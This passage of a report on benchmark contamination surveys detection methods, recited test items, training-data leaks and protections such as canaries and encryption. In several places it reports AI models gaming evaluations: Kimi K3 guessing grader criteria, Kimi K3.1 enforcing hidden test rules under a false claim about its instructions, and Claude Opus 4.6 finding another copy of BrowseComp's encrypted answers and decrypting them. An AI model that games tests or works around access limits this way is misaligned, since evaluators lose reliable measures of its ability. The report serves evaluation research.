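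Zhang, Das and colleagues also examine two ways to find better comparison texts. One is to choose texts from just before and just after the date when the training data ends, so that they differ little in style or subject. This works only for texts from around that date, and developers do not always report the date accurately. The developer may also have collected data from the source of these texts a year earlier, in which case the model saw none of them and the test cannot detect anything.

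The other way is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites mention him. This objection is weaker for benchmarks, since a web page that reproduces a question and its answer is itself a leak, but it still applies to pages that only discuss the same subject.

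Random choice before publication solves the problem. If a benchmark's creators draw one meaningless string from a list of 1,000 and put it in the file, a clean model has no reason to prefer that string to the other 999. The tester ranks all of them by probability and flags the model if the true string is among the top k:

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ number of possible strings

With k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. The ordering test satisfies the same condition if the creators shuffled the items at random before publishing them, so Oren and colleagues ask creators to shuffle and to report it. Min-K% Prob has no such guarantee, because nobody chose the text of the question at random from a list of equally likely ones. Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept the recitation of a long, unpredictable passage as evidence, if the prompt does not reveal it.

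### One item or many

Even with a valid comparison, a single item is hard to detect. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA, which compares the target model with reference models trained on similar data. They trained the reference models themselves, with up to a billion parameters and on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. LiRA did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The signal is therefore weak even for a tester with resources that outsiders to a commercial model lack.

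*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. For example, if training on an item raises its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the effect is too small to detect from that item alone. Averaged over 1,000 independent items, the effect is 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2 standard errors, which the tester can detect if they know the average score for a clean model.

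Pooling magnifies mistakes in the comparison just as much. If the benchmark's items are easier than the comparison items by the same tenth of a standard deviation, a model that has never seen the benchmark will produce an equally convincing result.

The CoDeC method does not need a separate set of unseen texts. It measures how a model's confidence in an item changes when the prompt also includes other items from the same dataset. These added items tend to raise confidence less if the model was trained on the dataset. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), CoDeC also reacts to training on related data or machine-written imitations of the dataset. This makes it harder to evade, but a positive result could mean either that the test set leaked or that the model was legitimately trained on similar questions.

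### How post-training hides the signal

These methods mostly detect text that the model has learned to predict, and later training can remove that trace but leave the higher score. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* added half the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model, to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It then used ten detectors to separate the leaked questions from the rest. Because an outsider would not have the training solutions, the detectors scored eight of the model's own replies to each question.

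After fine-tuning, LiRA reached an average AUC of 0.89, and the simplest detector, the model's average log-probability, reached 0.75. A short run of reinforcement learning with GRPO, using only clean questions, lowered these figures to 0.80 and 0.61. After a longer run of 156 steps, Min-K% Prob and similar detectors performed close to chance. The leaky model still scored higher on the benchmarks after the short run, averaging 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model that had clean fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning.

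The study traces the loss of the signal to the limits that GRPO places on each update. Correct replies to unseen questions vary more than those to leaked ones, and the limits reduce the influence of the most unusual replies. The model then grows more confident in its ordinary correct replies to unseen questions, until they look much like its replies to leaked ones. Without the limits, the AUC of the simplest detector fell by two points instead of 14. Forgetting does not explain the loss, since four more passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak.

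Leaks were even harder to detect when they came in the last stage of training. The researchers took four models that could already reason well and fine-tuned them on only the leaked half of the benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.4% to 60.1% on the benchmarks. Across the four models, LiRA averaged an AUC of 0.60 and completion probes averaged 0.53. Log-probabilities had risen about equally on both halves, so the supposedly unseen half was no longer a clean comparison.

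Test questions can also leak during reinforcement learning, when the model is rewarded for answering them correctly. The model never trains on a fixed solution, so it has no particular text to memorise. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) leaked half the problems from two years of AIME and two sets of logic puzzles this way. Five older detectors, including Min-K% Prob, had average AUCs between 0.42 and 0.59.

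Their own method, Self-Critique, looks for a model that is stuck on one way of solving a problem. The model first answers normally, then sees its answer and must produce a different solution. At each token, the method calculates how uncertain the model was, using the entropy of the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

It then compares the two sequences of entropies:

score = cosine similarity of the sequences × (shorter length ÷ longer length)

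A high score means that the second attempt closely followed the first. A problem with only one sensible solution could produce a high score even if the model had not practised it. The method needs the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, and on AIME 2025 the top three worked almost as well as the top 50.

None of these results comes with a fixed false-positive rate, so the last column of the table gives estimates from the bell-curve conversion.

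| When the leak occurred | Detector | Average AUC | Estimated detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LiRA | 0.89 | 54% |
| Fine-tuning, then clean GRPO | LiRA | 0.80 | 33% |
| Fine-tuning | Average log-probability | 0.75 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning, then clean GRPO | Average log-probability | 0.61 | 11% |
| Last stage of a reasoning model | LiRA | 0.60 | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B | Self-Critique | 0.70 | 18% |
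| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Self-Critique | 0.64 | 13% |

Some of the test sets are also small. Each year of AIME has 30 problems, so Tao and colleagues could compare only 15 leaked problems with 15 others. Self-Critique's AUC of 0.72 on AIME 2025 therefore has a margin of error of about 0.18 either way from chance alone. Its AUCs on the logic puzzles, 0.63 to 0.67 for the two models in the table, come from larger test sets.

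### The Poisoned Chalice competition

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tested detectors on program code. The organisers chose StarCoder2 and Mellum, two families of code models with public training data. The seen files came from that data, and the unseen files came from a collection that excludes copies and near-copies of it. Entrants developed their methods on StarCoder2. The organisers ran the final test on new files, using StarCoder2-3B and also Mellum, which the entrants had not seen.

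Only two teams submitted a method. The winner, SERSEM, gives less weight to routine syntax and more to parts that reflect a programmer's habits, such as comments, long names and notes marked "TODO". It also examines the model's internal activations, so it cannot work on a model available only through a company's service. SERSEM had an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The other entry and three standard methods, including Min-K% Prob, scored between 0.563 and 0.613. The other entry had scored 0.66 on its team's own held-out files, but it scored 0.591 on StarCoder2-3B in the final test.

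The organisers ranked the methods by AUC because researchers have not agreed on an acceptable false-positive rate. They also plotted each method's detection rate against its false-positive rate, but did not list the values. By the bell-curve conversion, at a false-positive rate of 5%, SERSEM would catch about 28% of the files that StarCoder2-3B had seen, and the other methods between 8% and 10%. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 100 have leaked. A detector with SERSEM's rates would flag 28 leaked items and 45 clean ones, so most of the flagged items would be clean. If an evaluator deleted every flagged item, 72 leaked ones would remain. *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) identifies such leftovers as a common failing of attempts to extract a clean subset from a leaked test.

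SERSEM's lead may also be partly due to how Katzy and colleagues selected the files. To remove easy clues, they trained a simple classifier to tell seen from unseen files by their words, and kept only the files it misclassified. Reversing the classifier's predictions would therefore sort the remaining files perfectly, and a method fitted to labelled files could learn the same reversed clue. Running SERSEM on a model that trained on neither set of files would test this. If SERSEM still separated the two sets, it would be responding to differences between the files and not to the model's memory.

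## Test items recited by released models or found in their training data

Statistical detectors measure small differences in probability, and many of the items they flag turn out not to have leaked. Evidence of leakage is much stronger when a model recites a test item that was not in its prompt, provided the item is too long and specific to guess. A copy of the item in the training data proves leakage, but few developers publish their data. Investigators found both kinds of evidence in 2026.

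### Recited bug fixes

SWE-bench Verified is easy to leak because its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects whose code, bug reports and release notes are public. OpenAI retired the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaks in GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

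OpenAI used GPT-5 to question each model being tested. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, reference fix and hidden tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. It could change its questions from turn to turn and write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. When the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the one example they published for each model.

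The three examples are not equally convincing. Gemini received only the ID of a task from the web framework Django and a request for the task's exact text. It described the bug, a pattern for checking usernames that accepted a trailing line break, and wrote out the fix with the right file, line numbers and replacement characters. It is very hard to see how it could have done this unless its training data included the task or the fix.

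GPT-5.2 received a task ID and a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It produced the two lines of code that the real fix had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the lines before some code that looks for the username under another name, when they should come after it. As a result, the function would reject some logins that the real fix accepts.

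Opus 4.5 received a task ID and a summary of a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. It quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. However, the fix deleted these lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code. Opus could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the library without seeing the fix or the benchmark.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems or solutions. It gives no overall rate, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. A rate would also be hard to interpret. The interrogator was given the answer and had 15 attempts to extract it, so the count would depend on the number of attempts, and OpenAI reports no control run on tasks too new for the models to have seen. Like other evidence of leakage, a rate also wouldn't show how many points the leak had added to a model's score.

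### Tests that demand an unstated name

The same article reports a second problem with the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve 138 of the tasks consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each of these. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on one way of writing the solution. A task from the code checker Pylint asks for diagrams that show type hints, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another one crashes the tests.
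- In 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the description leaves out. A change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.
- The other seven have assorted faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them. Faulty tests should be most common among such tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, and every other task were fair, a model could not honestly score above 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

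GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that the name came from its knowledge of Django's releases. The reasoning mentioned an `edit_only` parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and included a prediction that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. Django introduced the parameter in version 4.1.

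This example combines format overfitting and leakage. The tests accept only one form of a correct answer, much as a strict answer extractor accepts only one phrase. With an extractor, the prompt usually states the phrase, so a model that follows instructions can comply, but here the prompt doesn't give the required name. A model that has seen the fix knows the name and passes, while an equally capable model that hasn't seen it writes working code and fails. The faulty test therefore understates the second model's ability and gives the first model points for having seen the fix.

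The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score on the benchmark had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). OpenAI doesn't claim that memory explains all 31, and a model might simply guess a natural name such as `get_annotation`. The feature GPT-5.2 recalled is also in a released version of Django, so the model could have learned about it without seeing the benchmark or even the fix itself.

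*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, gives a useful rule for such cases: "test instances may be hidden, but task requirements should not be". If the public description asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, an unseen JSON file is a fair test, but a YAML file isn't, because the description doesn't mention that format. The tests for `edit_only` and `get_annotation` are both unfair by this rule. Stating the names in the descriptions would make the tasks fair and remove one advantage of a leak.

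### The recommended replacement

In February, OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro instead. It had questioned models about that benchmark and found some leaked tasks there too, but the cases were fewer and milder, and no model had recited a complete fix. In July 2026 the company withdrew the advice because an audit had found that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents with access to each project's code then examined the flagged tasks, and the researcher supervising them made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, also examined the flagged tasks and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither group examined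 the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Overly strict tests and incomplete or misleading descriptions make correct solutions fail. Tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. That leaves roughly 25% of the tasks with faults that should make a correct solution fail, so a model that relied only on the descriptions should pass no more than about 75% of the tasks. But OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

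If the engineers were right, the leading model must have passed many tasks whose tests were unfair. It could have guessed the missing detail, remembered it, or looked it up, as Cursor's audit found Claude Opus 4.8 doing on this benchmark. Or the engineers may have been too strict about what a capable programmer can infer from the surrounding code. They marked more tasks as broken than the agents did, and the agents could run the tests and inspect the code. By the agents' count, the ceiling is about 77%, which is still below the best score.

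### Base models that recite the next question

A base model can recite test items without being asked to. When an evaluator shows it a few solved questions and then a new one, it tends to answer and then continue the pattern with more questions and answers. Evaluation software normally cuts off this extra text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* let four public base models continue to a fixed length on 20 benchmarks, then compared every question they wrote with the rest of the same test set.

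This is stronger evidence than Wu and colleagues got by having Qwen complete questions from their first halves, because the prompt contains no part of the recited item.

The paper counts an item as recited only if the model's output matches the full question, every option or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. For most programming problems, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program does not count.

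After the OpenBookQA question about saving money for a vacation, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered B and then wrote out 15 more questions in the order of the test file, 14 of which matched completely. After the GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, it continued with the next two problems and their worked solutions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, both ERNIE and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced a typing error ("examble") from the original. The table shows the percentage of items in each test set that the models recited in full. GPQA here means the main set of 448 questions, which is larger than GPQA Diamond.

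| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MMLU | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Chance cannot explain ERNIE's results on the first four benchmarks. ERNIE also recited the questions in the order of the test files, which would be unlikely if it had seen only scattered questions on web pages. It probably trained on whole copies of some of these files. The results do not show whether a developer added the copies deliberately or a web crawl collected them unnoticed.

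WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by a single word, so a model shown one in the prompt can write the other without having seen it in training. The benchmark tests whether a model can tell whom a sentence refers to. In one sentence, Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always gets the easier cases, and the answer is Maria. Changing "easier" to "harder" makes the answer Sarah. All four models "recited" between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited almost nothing elsewhere, and the paper warns against reading these matches as leakage.

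A low figure does not show that a model never saw the test items either, as the paper acknowledges. Each run ends after a set number of tokens, only 256 for MMLU, which limits how much a model can recite. Shuffled or reworded copies in the training data can also escape detection, as they can with the ordering test.

The rule can miss many recited questions, as it does on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval but has more tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% of the items counted as leaked, because the solutions it wrote with the questions seldom matched the reference solutions. MiMo recited 72.0% of the questions, and 7.9% of the items counted as leaked.

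### What zero credit does to a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also proposes a way to correct a score, called the Anti-Hack score. The evaluator runs the benchmark normally, marks every recited item wrong, and still divides by the full number of items. Of the earlier formula for a leaky score, (1 − f)p + fm, this keeps only the first term:

Anti-Hack score = (1 − f)p

Here f is the share of items the model recited, m its accuracy on those items and p its accuracy on the others.

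ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first place among the four models to last. MiMo falls from 80.01 to 75.03, Hy3 from 79.86 to 78.55 and DeepSeek from 77.95 to 76.48.

The correction greatly overestimates inflation. A leak inflates a score by f(m − p), but the Anti-Hack score subtracts all of fm, including the points the model would have earned without the leak. If a model recites half of an easy test and gets 90% right on both halves, the leak has added nothing to its score, but its Anti-Hack score is 45%.

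Dividing an Anti-Hack score by 1 − f gives p, the model's accuracy on the items it did not recite. The table shows this calculation for ERNIE, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on items not recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 (six items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |
| GPQA | 59.2 | 32.8 | 50 |

On OpenBookQA, ERNIE did almost as well on the 73 questions it did not recite as on the 427 it did. Counting only unrecited questions across all 20 benchmarks gives averages of about 84 for ERNIE, 80 for MiMo and Hy3, and 78 for DeepSeek, so ERNIE would keep its lead. Its fall from first to last therefore comes from giving recited questions zero credit, not from poor results on the rest.

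However, this second calculation probably overstates ERNIE's performance. A model that recites 427 of a file's 500 questions in order has very likely trained on the other 73 as well, in which case its accuracy on them is just as contaminated. Because the Anti-Hack score gives no credit for recited answers and the remaining items may also have leaked, ERNIE's average without the leaks probably lies between 69 and 84, a range too wide to determine where it ranks.

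GPQA is more informative, because ERNIE recited a smaller part of it and the questions are hard. ERNIE answered 76% of the 155 recited questions correctly but only 50% of the other 293. If the two groups are equally difficult, the leak added about nine points to its overall score, slightly more than its lead over the next-best models, which scored 50.9%. But the recited questions could be easier or better known. Comparing the other three models' scores on the two groups would test this, since none of those models recited any complete GPQA question.

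ERNIE's average falls further, to 60.93, if an item counts as leaked whenever the model reproduces the question, even without the options or the answer. ERNIE ranks last under either matching rule. The averages also still include the false matches on WinoGrande. These lower DeepSeek's score on that benchmark by about ten points and its overall average by half a point, which is a third of its total drop.

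The Anti-Hack score is still useful as a stress test for Hy3 and DeepSeek, which recited few items. Both keep almost their whole score even under the harshest assumption, so the detected leaks could not have affected their results much. For ERNIE, the Anti-Hack score shows only that the published score cannot be trusted.

### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Recitation is harder to recognise in an agent, because most of its output is planning and commands. Terminal-Bench gives agents a task but not the tests. On November 3, 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, in 23.3% of its attempts Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor,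 Kimi K3, never did. When the investigators edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the old rule.

Comparing the two models suggests that the rules entered during post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro, across hundreds of kinds of task. The tests themselves could have been in the data, or the model could have practised on the tasks and learned from its rewards which outputs pass, without ever reading a test. Either would count as leakage, and the published evidence doesn't distinguish them.

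*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In the first, the models solved the tasks normally. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning and had the model list the instructions it had received. A judge model then looked for hidden rules that did not appear in the task. For normal solving, the rules also had to be absent from the output of the agent's tools. The table shows the number of tasks with at least one such rule.

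| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

Asking for a list clearly had a large effect, more than tripling the rate for K3.1 and raising it almost sixfold for K3. A model told to list its instructions may fill the list with plausible inventions, and some of these will match a real test. The figures from normal solving are more relevant to benchmark scores, but they rest on ten tasks in all. If the two models were equally likely to produce such statements, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about one time in 50. The 14.3% is also not comparable with the original 23.3%, because the original figure is a share of attempts and the replication's is a share of tasks, with one attempt at each.

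The judge is another source of uncertainty. It has to decide whether a statement matches a hidden rule and whether the agent could have found that rule in the task, and it may well mistake a good guess for recall. In one task, the agent must harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. K3.1 listed the ranges of all four voices exactly as they appear in the hidden tests, although the task gives no ranges. But harmony textbooks teach conventional ranges, so if the tests use those, the match is weaker evidence of memorisation.

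Another case is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 considered an extra correction and rejected it on the false grounds that its instructions forbade it, even though there was a physical reason to apply it. The value it submitted fell within the range the hidden test accepts.

Kimi K3 is also an unusual choice of control, because it tends to speculate about graders. For *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, LatchBio ran K3 on its own biology benchmarks and searched the model's reasoning for phrases such as "the grader" or "reference solution". K3 referred to the evaluation in about 61% of its runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Grok 4.5. On a separate benchmark, removing every mention of grading from the prompt made almost no difference (29% without the mentions and 26% with them).

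LatchBio treats these rates as a lower bound because a keyword search misses other wordings. The search can also count unrelated remarks, since its patterns include ordinary phrases such as "required fields". Still, the habit of guessing a grader's criteria was evidently present before K3.1. If the extra training made K3.1 better at guessing them, the model would state more of the hidden rules without having seen any.

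The edited tasks are the best evidence against that explanation. An agent that infers rules from the task should adapt when the task changes, and K3.1 did not. As with MaxxBench, an agent might also miss an unusual new instruction by default, so the evidence would be stronger if K3 had followed the same edits. Another check would be to test both models on new tasks with hidden rules before publishing the tasks. A model that is good at inferring rules would still state some of them, which a model relying on memory could not do.

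### Reworded GPQA questions in an open dataset

All the evidence so far comes from what models write. Outsiders can inspect training data only when a developer publishes it, as a German consortium did in July 2026 with Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Shortly after the release, people reading QA-base, one of its datasets, noticed reworded questions from GPQA, including GPQA Diamond, in English and machine-translated German. The developers confirmed the leak in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).

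QA-base was meant to give the model practice with standard test formats. It contained reworded versions of the official training sets of 25 benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task, and it breaks no rule. But GPQA has no training set. Its questions are on Hugging Face in a single collection with the site's default label, "train". The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the whole test in QA-base. When the developers checked the rest of QA-base, they found that the same mistake had let in TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks, none of which they had used to evaluate the model.

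The developers had also tracked the model's scores during training and had seen nothing odd. Its GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when they added QA-base to the training mix. Scores on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects rose by nine points in the same period, and HumanEval scores rose by 18. The developers conclude that a small quantity of reworded test items produces a slow rise that looks just like real progress.

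It is unknown how many of the 11 points came from the leak, but comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano gives some indication. The two models have the same architecture but different mixes of training data. Before the correction, Soofi S led by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The two are nearly level on related tests, with Soofi S 1.1 points ahead on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, 1.2 ahead on ARC Challenge and 0.2 behind on MMLU-Pro. A large lead on the leaked test alone would be suspicious, but Soofi S also leads by 15 points on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, so large differences can have other causes.

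The developers had made a much bigger error of another kind on those mathematics problems. Their evaluation software at first stopped each reply at a blank line or after 1,024 tokens, which cut off many solutions before the final answer, and Soofi S scored 9.8%. After they removed the blank-line rule and raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, it scored 79.4%. The difference of about 70 points is several times the whole rise on GPQA Diamond.

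The developers removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model they had compared, and published a corrected dataset. They now use a hand-made list to check which part of each benchmark is meant for training, and they search the training data for word sequences that also occur in their tests. The list addresses the cause of this leak, which the search alone might well have missed because the questions had been reworded.

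Publishing the data made the discovery possible. The strict continuation method would not have counted the reworded questions as matches, and the training curves looked normal. Readers of the dataset could see the questions, and the developers could trace them to one line of reasoning in their software and list every affected benchmark. Nicolas Flores Herr of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS, which took part in the project, said publicly that the incident shows the open approach works. If a developer with secret data made the same mistake with the same label, nobody outside could notice.

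The Decoder reports that the consortium is releasing its training code and some intermediate versions of the model, and that others can reconstruct about 99% of the training mix. Someone with enough computing power could therefore repeat the later stage of training without the GPQA items and measure the leak's effect directly, an experiment that closed models do not allow. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of another open model, Olmo 3, for a less obvious problem, material that serves the same purpose as a benchmark's items without being copied from them.

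Ellamind, a company in the consortium with a stake in the outcome, confirmed Soofi S's other results on test data that the model could not have seen. QA-base was also published, so anyone who downloaded it before the correction has reworded GPQA questions that are not marked as test items, and may have trained another model on them.

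## Trials of ways to protect a fixed test set

Once a model has memorised part of a benchmark, outsiders can seldom work out what it would have scored otherwise. Without the leaks, ERNIE's average could have been anywhere from about 69 to 84. New questions avoid the problem but are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Benchmark owners and developers have therefore tried to protect the tests they already have.

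### Filtering the training data

Decontamination means removing test items and near-copies from training data. The usual filter looks for word sequences that a training document shares with a test item. The GSM8K problem about Janet begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and a paraphrase of it begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The two sentences share five of their seven words but no three-word sequence, so a filter for three-word sequences would catch a copy of the original and miss the paraphrase.

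Real filters require much longer matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which is also the source of the paraphrase, reports that OpenAI looked for matches of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. The two versions of Janet's problem never share more than four words in a row. Requiring shorter matches would catch more paraphrases but would also delete uncontaminated text. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different group theory questions that a filter can confuse because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers.

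To find out whether such misses matter, they had a language model reword test items until the filter no longer flagged them, then fine-tuned models on the rewordings. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. On HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python solutions, and to 48.2% after training on translations into C. The MMLU models were trained on the rewordings 16 times over, far more than an accidental leak would involve. The starting scores for MMLU and GSM8K came from prompts with five solved examples, while the fine-tuned models' prompts had none.

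Yang and colleagues proposed a two-step filter. Software first finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is a rewording. In CodeAlpaca, a training set written by GPT-3.5, this filter found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval. The number of judgements depends on the size of the test set, not the training set. With five candidates for each of GSM8K's 1,319 items, the model would make 6,595 judgements, though the software would still have to process the whole training set to find the candidates.

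Developers continue to rely on text matching. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, describes three filters:

- One removes documents that contain at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test.
- One compares sequences of 20 tokens and removes documents that overlap by more than 40% with any test.
- One removes documents that contain certain marker strings.

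All three have gaps. A forum page that discusses four test questions would pass the first. Changing every twentieth token of a document would alter every 20-token sequence in it, so the second would miss it. The third works only if someone has added the marker.

Anthropic found that some test material had still reached the training data. On a problem from AIME 2025, Opus 4.5 had to find a fraction in lowest terms and add its numerator and denominator. It arrived at 27,903/32,768, which gives a sum of 60,671, but then wrote that the sum was 237, the correct answer. Anthropic searched the training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models. The system card gives no estimate of how many points this material added to the model's score.

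### Marker strings

A canary is a unique, meaningless string that benchmark owners put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, introduced the practice in 2022. A canary works only if everyone who copies an item also copies the string, and if developers remove every document that contains it.

Developers have not consistently filtered out documents that contain canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists five models that can reproduce a canary: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Google chose not to filter by canary and searches for the text of benchmark questions instead. The post describes this method as weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google did not list. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger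 because it also catches copies of questions without the string. The two filters miss different documents, and the commenter would prefer to use both.

Opus 4.5 is the more puzzling case because Anthropic reports that it did filter for the BIG-bench canary. A copy of the canary with a line break or a changed character might pass an exact-match filter, but outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

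A model that reproduces a canary string has not necessarily seen any test items. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from the model's reproduction of the string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, and Google's filter would remove a benchmark's questions while leaving those posts in place. The reproduction is therefore weak evidence of leakage, although it is good evidence that Google ignored the string.

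Owners also need a rule for deciding when a model has reproduced their canary. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, looks first for an exact copy of its 28-character string and then for near-copies. It slides a window along the model's output and calculates:

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn the window into the canary ÷ length of the longer string)

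One wrong character gives a similarity of 27/28, or 96%. Only the last six characters of this canary are arbitrary, since the rest spells out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed the predictable part but got the ending wrong would still reach at least 22/28, or 79%, so a low threshold would flag guesses. A longer random ending would avoid this.

*AgentFairBench* puts the same string in its public repository and on every item of its private set. The string is meant to show that the private set has leaked if a model can reproduce it but the model's developer never had access to the repository. Since anyone can crawl a public repository, few developers could prove that they never had access. Using a different string in each place would show which one the model was trained on.

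### Encrypted answers

Owners can also encrypt a test file so that a web crawl collects only unreadable characters. This requires less work from developers than a canary does, because they don't have to filter the file out of their training data. But if the owner publishes the key so that others can run the test, encryption prevents only accidental leakage.

BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure facts on the web, encrypts its answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. The decryption key was in public source code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model's web tool could not read the original file, so the model found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

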